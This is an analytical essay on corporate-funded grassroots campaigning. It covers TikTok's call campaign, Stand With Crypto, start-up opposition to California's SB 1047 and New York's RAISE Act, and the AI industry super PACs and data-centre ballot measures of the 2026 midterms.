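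It's less clear that the calls changed the outcome. The bill had support from both parties, the Speaker and the White House, so it would probably have passed the committee without the calls. Semafor cites a report that the calls enraged some undecided members, which may have turned a comfortable majority into a unanimous one.

President Biden signed the law that April. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day. President Trump then took office and ordered his officials not to enforce the law, and he extended the delay several times. In January 2026, a year after the law's deadline, a joint venture led by American investors took over TikTok's American business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%. This was roughly the sale Congress had required, and it let users keep the app.

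Trump had himself tried to force a sale of TikTok in 2020. By 2024 he was campaigning on the app, and he later credited it with helping him win young voters. Biden's campaign had also joined in February 2024, although officials in his administration helped with the bill's technical language, according to Axios. This looks much more like platform power than the phone calls do, since both men wanted access to TikTok's audience without users having to call them. Another explanation for Trump's change of mind is that one of ByteDance's largest American investors was also a major Republican donor.

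### Stand With Crypto

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, wanted something more permanent than a message in an app, so it launched Stand With Crypto on 14 August 2023. At the time, the main US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was suing Coinbase. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase launches Stand With Crypto Alliance* reported that the group's website showed 52,269 "advocates" on the first day.

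The number passed one million in June 2024, and the group claimed more than 3.1 million in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Stand with Crypto Seeks to Mobilize More Than 3.1 Million Advocates* (2026). Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had set a "stretch goal" of four million in a post that White reproduces. People could join anonymously by filling in a quick online form, although the group's chief strategist told CoinDesk (2024) that the vast majority had given a physical address. The National Smokers Alliance had also claimed three million members, and its requirements for joining were much the same.

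Most members had less at stake than TikTok's users. Stricter rules might have limited what they could trade on an American exchange or lowered the price of their coins, but nobody was proposing to take the coins away. The immediate threat was to Coinbase's business.

The number of messages members sent is the best evidence of what they did. After about two months, the group had some 80,000 supporters and had sent 16,000 messages to lawmakers, according to CoinDesk's *Coinbase-Backed Advocacy Group Enlists Crypto Masses, Raises $2M From 80,000* (2023). By June 2024, almost a million members had produced over 200,000 emails and calls, Fortune (2024) reports. Both counts come to about one message for every five members, so fewer than one in five took part if some people contacted lawmakers more than once. That is still a far better response than TikTok's, but the group had months to collect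 these messages, and an email takes less effort than a call.

Stand With Crypto's members gave very little money. In July 2024 the group's website said that "crypto advocates" had donated $179 million. White showed in *Issue 62* of a newsletter critical of the industry that over 99% of this had gone to Fairshake, a separate super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Four companies had provided more than 90% of Fairshake's funds. The group's own political committee had raised $13,690 from seven people, at least four of whom worked for Stand With Crypto or Coinbase.

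That last figure understates what the members gave, because the website sent their donations to a related nonprofit. By the group's count, these donations came to $1.49 million, or a little over a dollar for each of its 1.3 million advocates at the time. Members of the National Smokers Alliance had paid about two and a half cents each.

Coinbase was open about having founded the group, so it was not a front group like Get Government Off Our Back. But corporate money was misleadingly presented as donations from ordinary owners. Fortune (2024) also reports that the organisers of a rally in March 2024 had arranged for queues to stretch around the block, and that the event "felt a bit forced".

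There is little evidence on whether members vote as the group would like. Its director, Mason Leno, said in October 2026 that some supporters considered crypto a high priority, while others had historically been less likely to vote. The group had 50 state chapters and 47 college chapters, and advocates from 24 of the state chapters had contacted voters in 21 races, according to EconoTimes' *Stand With Crypto Mobilizes Advocates Across 21 U.S. Midterm Races* (2026). The group has many members' addresses, so it could compare them with public voting records, which would at least show how many members vote.

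Members may also disagree with the group about whom to vote for. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in 2024 that the group graded politicians on crypto while ignoring related issues such as encrypted messaging and privacy. Someone who bought cryptocurrency because they distrust surveillance might reasonably reject a candidate the group gave an A.

Fairshake's money was probably much more important than the members, because politicians had more reason to fear its advertising than a few hundred emails. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million on advertising against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of the industry, who lost. Armstrong said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The following year Congress passed the Genius Act, which set rules for one kind of cryptocurrency on terms the industry largely supported. The members'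 messages don't seem to have annoyed anyone as TikTok's calls did, and they may have made it easier for sympathetic politicians to justify their support.

Stand With Crypto's record of endorsements is weak evidence of its strength, because 82% of the candidates it endorsed in 2024 already had at least a 75% chance of winning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

The crypto industry did badly in the 2026 midterms. Its committees spent more than $170 million, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. Over $64 million of crypto money went into Ohio, where Brown ran again and won. AI companies and investors also had super PACs, which were closely following the crypto model, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). In an early count by White that included both industries' committees,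 the candidates they backed lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. With more results in, White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, still found that most of the money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates.

Democrats did very well that year, so the industry's candidates in Ohio and elsewhere might have lost even with a real bloc of crypto voters behind them. If Stand With Crypto's members were spread evenly across the country, about 100,000 of them lived in Ohio. Brown's victory doesn't show how those members voted, but it gives other politicians less reason to worry about their votes.

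## Developers, start-ups and small firms against technology and AI bills

Uber, TikTok and Coinbase mostly appealed to their customers. When California tried to regulate frontier AI in 2024, many of the most visible opponents were people who built things with it. They included start-up founders, their investors, and programmers and academics who worked on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These people had more at stake than most TikTok viewers and could explain the technology to a legislator. But the bill applied directly to almost none of them, so they had to argue that it would hurt them indirectly.

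### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the main threshold.

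Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. Annual outside audits would start in 2026. If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a later violation.

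### Who opposed the bill

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and would have had to obey it if they kept building larger models. Companies in this position disagreed about the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", and Elon Musk, who ran the AI company xAI, endorsed it, according to The American Prospect.

Much of the public argument came from firms below the threshold. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young start-ups, wrote a letter whose signatories included over 140 AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. Both investors said they spoke for "little tech", but both owned part of OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Y Combinator hired its first lobbyist in California,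 and a16z hired one with close ties to Governor Gavin Newsom.

Other people objected on principle, because they thought that governments should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate its development, or that Congress rather than a state should make the rules. Many of them would have opposed the bill whatever threshold it set.

People from these groups signed an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto. It had 228 signatures by mid-September, though at least four people appear twice. Most of the signatories whose jobs are clear worked at start-ups, but the list also includes three people from a16z, several employees of Meta and Nvidia, and five from the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist.

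Anyone could sign through a form on the website and add a message to the governor. Some messages describe particular businesses, and one manager wrote that AI was "overblown marketing". They don't look like the letters that Reynolds's coordinators wrote for smokers. Investors had helped to spread the alarm, but many who responded clearly had their own opinions.

### The claim that developers could go to jail

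An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator claimed in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In a public reply on 1 July, Wiener (2024) called this a scare tactic, because perjury means knowingly lying under oath, not making a mistaken prediction. He also complained that the two investors had been giving founders inaccurate information through letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website.

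In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, a16z had made a narrower claim that was closer to the bill, that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state. In its August answer to Wiener, a16z (2024) conceded that he was "generally correct" about perjury, but argued that executives would have to swear to very uncertain judgements and might face charges if they left out some unlikely disaster. It said their lawyers would therefore tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less useful. This was a reasonable criticism of the drafting, but it did not support Y Combinator's claim.

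The legislature then removed the perjury penalty. Other amendments limited the shutdown requirement to models the developer controlled, added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and exempted safety plans from public records requests. Each of these changes dealt with a complaint in a16z's letter, but a16z still wanted a veto, so those complaints were probably not its main reason for opposing the bill.

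a16z also argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups, because many had already raised more than that. But raising $100 million is different from spending it on computing for a single model, and a company that can spend that much on one model is not small in the ordinary sense. The firm expected cheaper computing to bring many more models above the operations threshold. It was probably right, but falling prices would also have brought the cost of some of those models below $100 million, and so outside the law. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, published by the think tank Brookings (2024), attributes some of the wider dispute to possible misrepresentations of the bill's text.

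### The case for open-weight models

The critics with the best argument had little need for the jail claim. In August 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener together with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They supported the bill's aims and its plan for a public computing cluster, but said the bill would directly harm researchers and small businesses that depended on open models (Mozilla, 2024).

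A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses this control on release, and others can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. SB 1047 nevertheless required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the original model nor modified copies created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Mozilla and its allies compared this to holding the maker of a word processor responsible for a ransom note. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, from the research lab Answer.AI (2024), warned that only big businesses could make general-purpose tools under such liability.

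The Assembly committee supported the bill but acknowledged part of the problem. The original developer stayed responsible for a copy of its model until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing that made a model covered by the bill. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across such a range. Far less training can change how a model behaves. OpenAI said its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50–100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of words. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. On those figures, a stranger could alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used, and the developer would still be responsible for the result.

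A sensible company in that position might keep its weights private, even though the bill did not require it to. Start-ups that had built on its free models would then have to rent models from a few large companies, some of which might be their competitors. Academics would lose models whose internals they could study, including for safety research. An exemption for small firms would not prevent any of this, because their supplier would still have reason to withhold its models.

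Wiener's side had a fairly good reply. No publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations, so the law would not have covered any open model that start-ups were using. The final text required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a future model could help someone kill thousands of people, the developer's inability to recall it would be a strong reason not to publish it.

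The disagreement therefore depended a lot on how well developers could test for danger. With reliable tests, a company could publish a harmless model without much legal worry. But a16z was right that the field lacked standard safety tests in 2024, so a cautious company might have withheld harmless models along with dangerous ones. Nobody could say how many harmless models would be lost this way, and that loss has to be weighed against a small chance of a very large disaster.

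### Two polls with opposite results

In August 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll of 1,005 likely voters in which 46% opposed SB 1047 and 28% supported it. The pollster, Rosenblatt (2024), gives the full questions in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. Respondents read that "small startup companies" could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats". They also read that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The question did not mention catastrophic harm or give any argument for the bill.

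A developer would have owed $20 million for a first violation only if it had spent at least $200 million on computing for one model. Respondents had also been told in an earlier question that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, more than half the number the state already had.

A month later the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. Respondents read what the bill did and the main argument on each side, including possible harm to open-source AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support was lower, at 48% to 33%, when respondents had to side with one of two lists of well-known supporters and critics. In that question, the critics argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and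 smaller companies.

Opponents led by 18 points in the first poll, and supporters led by 37 points in the second. Opinion can't have moved that far in five weeks, so most of the difference must come from the wording. The joint poll is much more trustworthy, because each side could object to unfair questions. Even so, many respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot, and few would have contacted the governor about it.

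### The veto

The state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 to 1, and the Assembly passed the bill comfortably. The start-ups and their investors had failed to persuade the legislature, but, as with Trump's flavour ban, one politician could still stop the measure. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Governor Newsom's main reason for vetoing the bill was nearly the opposite of the start-ups' complaint that it might reach small developers. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous. He also mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

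Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who had opposed the bill, credited his allies for the veto. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, he singled out LeCun, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and a16z's Martin Casado, who had "organized significant community efforts". These efforts probably helped, since founders were more sympathetic opponents than Google. But Newsom had also heard from paid lobbyists and eight Democratic members of Congress from California, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, had publicly opposed the bill. The veto message doesn't show which of them persuaded him.

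### The Connected Commerce Council

The investors who fought SB 1047 signed their own letters. Amazon and Google had earlier paid for a much less open campaign through the Connected Commerce Council, a Washington trade group that claimed to speak for small businesses and listed thousands of them as members. In 2022, while Congress was considering antitrust rules for large online platforms, a Politico reporter called almost 200 of the listed members.

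Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members* reports that nearly all the businesses contacted had never heard of the council. Fight for the Future (2022), a digital rights group that opposes the big platforms, says that dozens had never heard of it. Both descriptions could be right if many of the calls went unanswered. Some owners had signed up for an event or a campaign without realising that this would count as support for the council's lobbying. A spokesperson for the council confirmed that Amazon and Google were its "sole" financial supporters. Even the National Smokers Alliance had recruiters who asked people to join, and the Beverly Hills restaurateurs knew they belonged to an association.

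The council did have some active members. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes a small, hand-picked group of business owners who repeated the companies' positions in public, including the head of a plumbing company who sat on the council's board. A legislator is more likely to listen to a small-business owner than to Google's lobbyist, so a few reliable speakers may have been more useful than a long list of members.

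The council also commissioned research on how much small firms needed the platforms. Its president, Ward (2020), told a House antitrust committee that 30% of small businesses would have closed completely or in part during the pandemic without digital tools. That may well be right, but the committee was investigating how the platforms used their market power, not proposing to take away email or online advertising. A firm that depends on Amazon can still want protection from it, and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an anti-monopoly group, was organising small businesses in favour of regulation.

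In June 2022 the Connected Commerce Council announced a survey in which small businesses opposed restrictions on integrated platform services "that save small businesses time and money". If the survey question used the same wording, owners were mostly being asked whether they wanted to lose something useful. They might have answered differently if the question had mentioned the fees they paid or the platforms' practice of promoting their own products.

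Congress did not pass the antitrust bill. Amazon and Google also lobbied against it directly, so it's hard to tell whether the council made any difference.

### State AI laws and federal preemption, 2025–2026

After the veto, investors set up the American Innovators Network as a permanent organisation for their start-up campaign. City & State New York (2025) describes it as a coalition of early-stage AI start-ups and venture capital firms. Its *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* lists six partners: the investors a16z and Y Combinator, and the technology companies Anyscale, Exowatt, Scale AI and Sourcegraph. At least three of the four companies had a16z as an investor. None of the partners was an ordinary small business like the plumbing company on the Connected Commerce Council's board.

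The network's first big target was New York's RAISE Act, which put safety duties on large AI developers. State records cited in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* show that the network had lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. One contract covered "grassroots mobilization" through social media, petitions and community outreach, and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The network also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other state bills. This was close to astroturf, since a paid firm was to find the public supporters, but the network put its own name on the campaign and published a list of its partners.

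The American Innovators Network claimed on its petition page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, that early-stage start-ups "could be forced to shut down". That claim was hard to support, since the law was aimed at large developers. Engine, a start-up policy group, made a more defensible argument in *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025), which was that developers who were liable for what users did might stop offering the models, particularly open ones, that start-ups relied on. The AI Alliance, an open-source group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, similarly warned that the bill would curb open development without improving security.

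Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. The American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* was much milder than the petition. The network welcomed her changes for smaller companies and said it shared the law's intent, but complained about a growing "patchwork" of state rules.

California had already passed a successor to SB 1047, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. It also protects whistleblowers. It left out the earlier bill's requirements for audits and a shutdown capability, and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which were most of what open-weight developers had feared. A start-up has little reason to worry about a rule that makes its AI supplier publish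 a safety plan.

The start-up groups also wanted preemption, as the cigarette companies had. In 2025 Congress considered a temporary block on state AI laws, and the network promised to have advocates in all 50 states contact their senators. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, apparently for this measure, includes the network, a16z, Google, Meta, the Meat Institute and the National Apartment Association. It also includes Americans for Tax Reform, which took part in the tobacco campaigns, and Americans for Prosperity, a successor to Citizens for a Sound Economy, which did too. The Senate rejected the block by 99 votes to 1. The companies kept trying, and by July 2026 AI super PACs were seeking a single national framework, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

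Small firms have a genuine interest in uniform rules because they can't afford to follow 50 different ones. This is a good argument against state laws on how businesses use AI, such as in hiring. It is much weaker against SB 53 and RAISE, which do not regulate ordinary start-ups. A general block on state AI laws would remove both kinds of law, so the largest developers could gain from the small firms' complaint.

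### Whether small firms need stronger models

Founders who opposed SB 1047 mostly talked about keeping access to affordable models. The head of FastCatalog.ai wrote to Newsom that the company relied on open-source AI for reasoning tasks. The founder of Puma.tech said that such models were the only way to compete with large companies, and the head of Tulip Trials, a health care company, said it could not do its work without them. Engine said start-ups use these models to build companies "in a cost-effective way". a16z also warned that businesses could suddenly lose a model if a court ordered its developer to shut it down.

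These are good reasons to oppose a law that might make suppliers withdraw their models or raise their prices, but weaker reasons to oppose a limit on training more powerful ones. Under such a limit, FastCatalog.ai could keep using the models it already had, which would probably get cheaper to run. None of these founders told Newsom that their company would fail if the next generation of models arrived a year late, though their statements may understate their interest in progress because the bill led them to talk about open models.

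Some firms do depend on better AI models. A start-up may be selling an AI agent that makes too many mistakes, and its investors may expect the next model to fix them. A coding company such as Sourcegraph could sell a better product if the models it uses improved. Axios (2026) reports that participants in a June 2026 discussion sponsored by the American Innovators Network warned that slow access to new AI tools would stop start-ups from competing. That would be a serious problem if large companies got the tools first. A limit that delayed everyone equally would do less damage to a start-up's competitive position, except against foreign rivals.

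Stronger models can also put start-ups out of business. If a company sells software that summarises contracts, the developer of the next general model may offer the same thing for free. The company might quietly welcome a delay in that model's release, but its investors may not if they also own a stake in OpenAI, because they would gain from frontier progress even if some of their smaller companies failed.

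So small firms depend heavily on cheap access to good models, but many could probably manage with existing ones for some time. It is uncertain how many could, and the Connected Commerce Council's surveys don't help because they were about online platforms. A better survey would ask owners two separate questions: what they would do if their current model doubled in price, and what they would do if the next one came a year late. It would also need to include ordinary businesses that use AI for invoices or customer emails, since founders backed by a16z or Y Combinator are not typical of them.

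## AI industry campaigns for voters' support, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, some of the investors who had organised start-ups against SB 1047 joined other wealthy donors to launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began with about $100 million. It backed candidates who favoured light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. According to Stan, the industry argued that differing state rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

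### Leading the Future and Build American AI

A few very rich people supplied much of Leading the Future's money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By October 2026 the group had raised more than $140 million (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*), about a third of it from Andreessen and Horowitz.

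The network also moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an investigation by the Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules for campaign spending. Leading the Future did not respond to the Intercept's request for comment.

Leading the Future does not seem to have tried to recruit ordinary members. The crypto industry had used both Fairshake's money and Stand With Crypto's list of supporters, but the AI donors copied only Fairshake. They may have thought a membership list would add little to $100 million of advertising, or doubted that many people would sign up to defend AI companies.

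Their effort to win over the public went mostly through Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future that does not have to disclose its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the group's original purpose as advertising for the industry's legislative aims in Congress and the states. By the following summer, it was mainly defending data centres, large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Moore's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that the group said it had $50 million for this campaign, which would start in three closely contested states.

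One Build American AI post began "Data centers are not evil" and went on to call them "job providers" (Ecarma, 2026, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*). The defensive opening suggests that the group knew many readers disliked data centres. In Ohio, it spent at least $2.54 million on television advertisements before the November election (Donnelly and Takver, 2026, *Pro-AI Data Center Group Spending At Least $2.54M on TV Ads*).

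Build American AI also paid social media influencers, as the journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed in WIRED in spring 2026. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a hostile press release about her findings, says the group's contractors sought "left-of-center" influencers for undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign promoted American AI and encouraged influencers to talk about the risks that Chinese progress in AI posed to jobs, privacy and national security.

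Paying influencers was a kind of astroturf, because followers would have taken a paid message for the influencer's own opinion. But the group was paying to reach people, not organising them. The National Smokers Alliance's recruiters at least collected names and addresses that the alliance could use again, whereas someone who watches a video about China has not agreed to do anything.

### OpenAI and the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

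In California, OpenAI instead campaigned for a law. In 2025 its lobbyists had opposed a bill on children's use of chatbots that the child advocacy group Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared rival ballot measures. In January 2026 they announced that they had merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The measure would require companies to identify young users and would let parents monitor and limit their children's use. The head of Common Sense Media called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

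The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child safety groups for endorsements. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the proposal, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Several people involved told the San Francisco Standard that they had not known about OpenAI's role. One non-profit leader complained of being left with "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

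OpenAI had openly announced its support for the measure, and its *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state that January, includes "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's official name. In August, OpenAI (2026) cited its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" in a letter to Newsom supporting a later bill on children and chatbots. But a charity that got an email from a parents' coalition had little reason to look up a state filing. If the invitations left out OpenAI's name, as Futurism's *Open Secrets* also reports, the coalition acted as a front group in its dealings with the people it was recruiting, even though a journalist could find its sponsor fairly easily.

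EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child safety campaigners in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They argued that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. The measure recalls Proposition 188, the Philip Morris measure that looked like a restriction on smoking. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, since Common Sense Media, an established critic of the industry, had negotiated the text. Still, OpenAI wanted parents' groups as allies, as Philip Morris had wanted restaurant owners, because the public was more likely to trust them.

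### The primary against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's largest fight was against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a rival network that has substantial backing from Anthropic and favours stronger safeguards, supported him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against Bores.

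Stan gives slightly higher figures for the race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future and about $15 million from Public First. By either count, the spending was unusually large for one House seat. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, finishing second.

Leading the Future had therefore kept a prominent supporter of AI regulation out of Congress. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's voters did not choose a candidate who wanted weaker rules. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Although he had reason to want to believe this after losing, the two networks had made AI a much bigger subject in the race than it would otherwise have been.

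Bores's defeat may still have frightened other state legislators who were considering an AI bill, though they would also have noticed the $15 million spent on his side. We cannot tell how much difference Leading the Future made, because voters had many other reasons to choose between two Democrats who broadly agreed on AI.

### The November elections

After the primaries, the AI super PACs became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending, probably about $3 million, had gone to contested general election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank.

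Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. That may well be why they held back, but there are more ordinary explanations. Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so the primary decides who wins, and spending has more effect there because fewer people vote. Some super PACs, as White has described, give small sums to near-certain winners to earn their goodwill. Unspent money can also worry politicians before the next election.

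Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among candidates in competitive races, its super PACs spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. They spent $4.8 million supporting her by Stan's count, or nearly $4.1 million by White's. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Andrews thought it useful to associate Graham with the AI industry, much as health campaigners had publicised Philip Morris's name in California.

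Together, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, including those backed by supporters of stronger regulation. For example, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a sitting Republican, who also lost. We would expect this pattern if voters were mostly rejecting Republicans rather than judging candidates on AI.

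A conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, did try to make AI itself an issue. It ran an advertisement for Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas that praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Marshall lost too, but the group spent only $81,000, so the race hardly tested its message.

In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI, including data centres, as at least a major influence on their choice for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The figure probably overstates AI's effect, because people asked about one issue tend to agree that it matters. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, is more careful and notes that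 a single issue rarely decides a statewide or national race, and that voters were also worried about prices, corruption and immigration raids.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. None of these super PACs had seriously asked people who rely on AI to defend it, so the losses don't prove that those people would refuse. Leading the Future spent its money persuading voters about candidates, and most of those voters may never have heard of the group.

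### Public First and the Guardrails Alliance

Neither Public First nor Leading the Future was a popular movement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections. That condition restricts how Anthropic's own money is spent, but a non-profit that gets money for advocacy may find it easier to raise money for other purposes. Like Leading the Future, Public First has one arm for each party, and it does not appear to depend on members' dues.

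Anthropic is in an unusual position because it would have to obey many of the rules that Public First supports. Its leaders may sincerely think frontier AI is dangerous. They may also expect the rules to cost Anthropic less than they cost its competitors, if it already follows similar practices. Voters have as much reason to ask who paid for Public First's advertisements as who paid for Leading the Future's.

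But Public First had an easier case to make to the public. In the joint poll on SB 1047, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, and Stanciuc mentions later polls in Iowa and Ohio in which voters put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race. Republican politicians and activists were probably harder to persuade, and in July 2026 the non-profit, Public First Action, announced a $15 million project to increase conservative support for safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

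The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that also wants stronger regulation, has a better claim to represent a constituency. It launched in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, labour unions and parents (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Two Democratic political operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, ran it and hoped to raise $15 million. The range of donors is encouraging, but we can't infer from it how many there were. Early employees of AI companies can be very rich, so a dozen of them could have given most of the money.

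In October the Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of advertising against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Two were Republicans and the third was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. All three races were too close to call when White published the first results. The alliance also spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, who lost.

The Guardrails Alliance's most impressive result may have been among technology workers rather than voters. In September Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from these workers, and Curi credits the alliance with an important part in rallying them. The donation was five times what the alliance had at its launch. AI companies compete hard for skilled staff, which presumably gives these workers more influence over an executive than an ordinary customer has.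 Some AI workers were organising against their own industry's political spending, which tobacco employees never did. Tobacco employees had mostly been indifferent to Forest's recruiting.

### The votes on data centres

The clearest test of public support came in local votes. On 3 November, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, including all 21 in Ohio, where Build American AI had advertised heavily on television.

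The exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, was a modest victory. Voters there rejected an extra review of industrial projects in general, including data centres, and some of them may have been thinking of factories or grain plants.

About 77% of voters across the measures opposed data centre development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Conserve Ohio, a volunteer movement with supporters in both parties, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Ruddock lists several Ohio towns where more than 70% voted for restrictions.

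These towns were not typical, because citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures, and citizens would usually do so only where opposition was already strong. The industry might have won more than once in a random sample of American towns, but national polls suggest that it would still have lost most of the time. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found local opposition of 70%.

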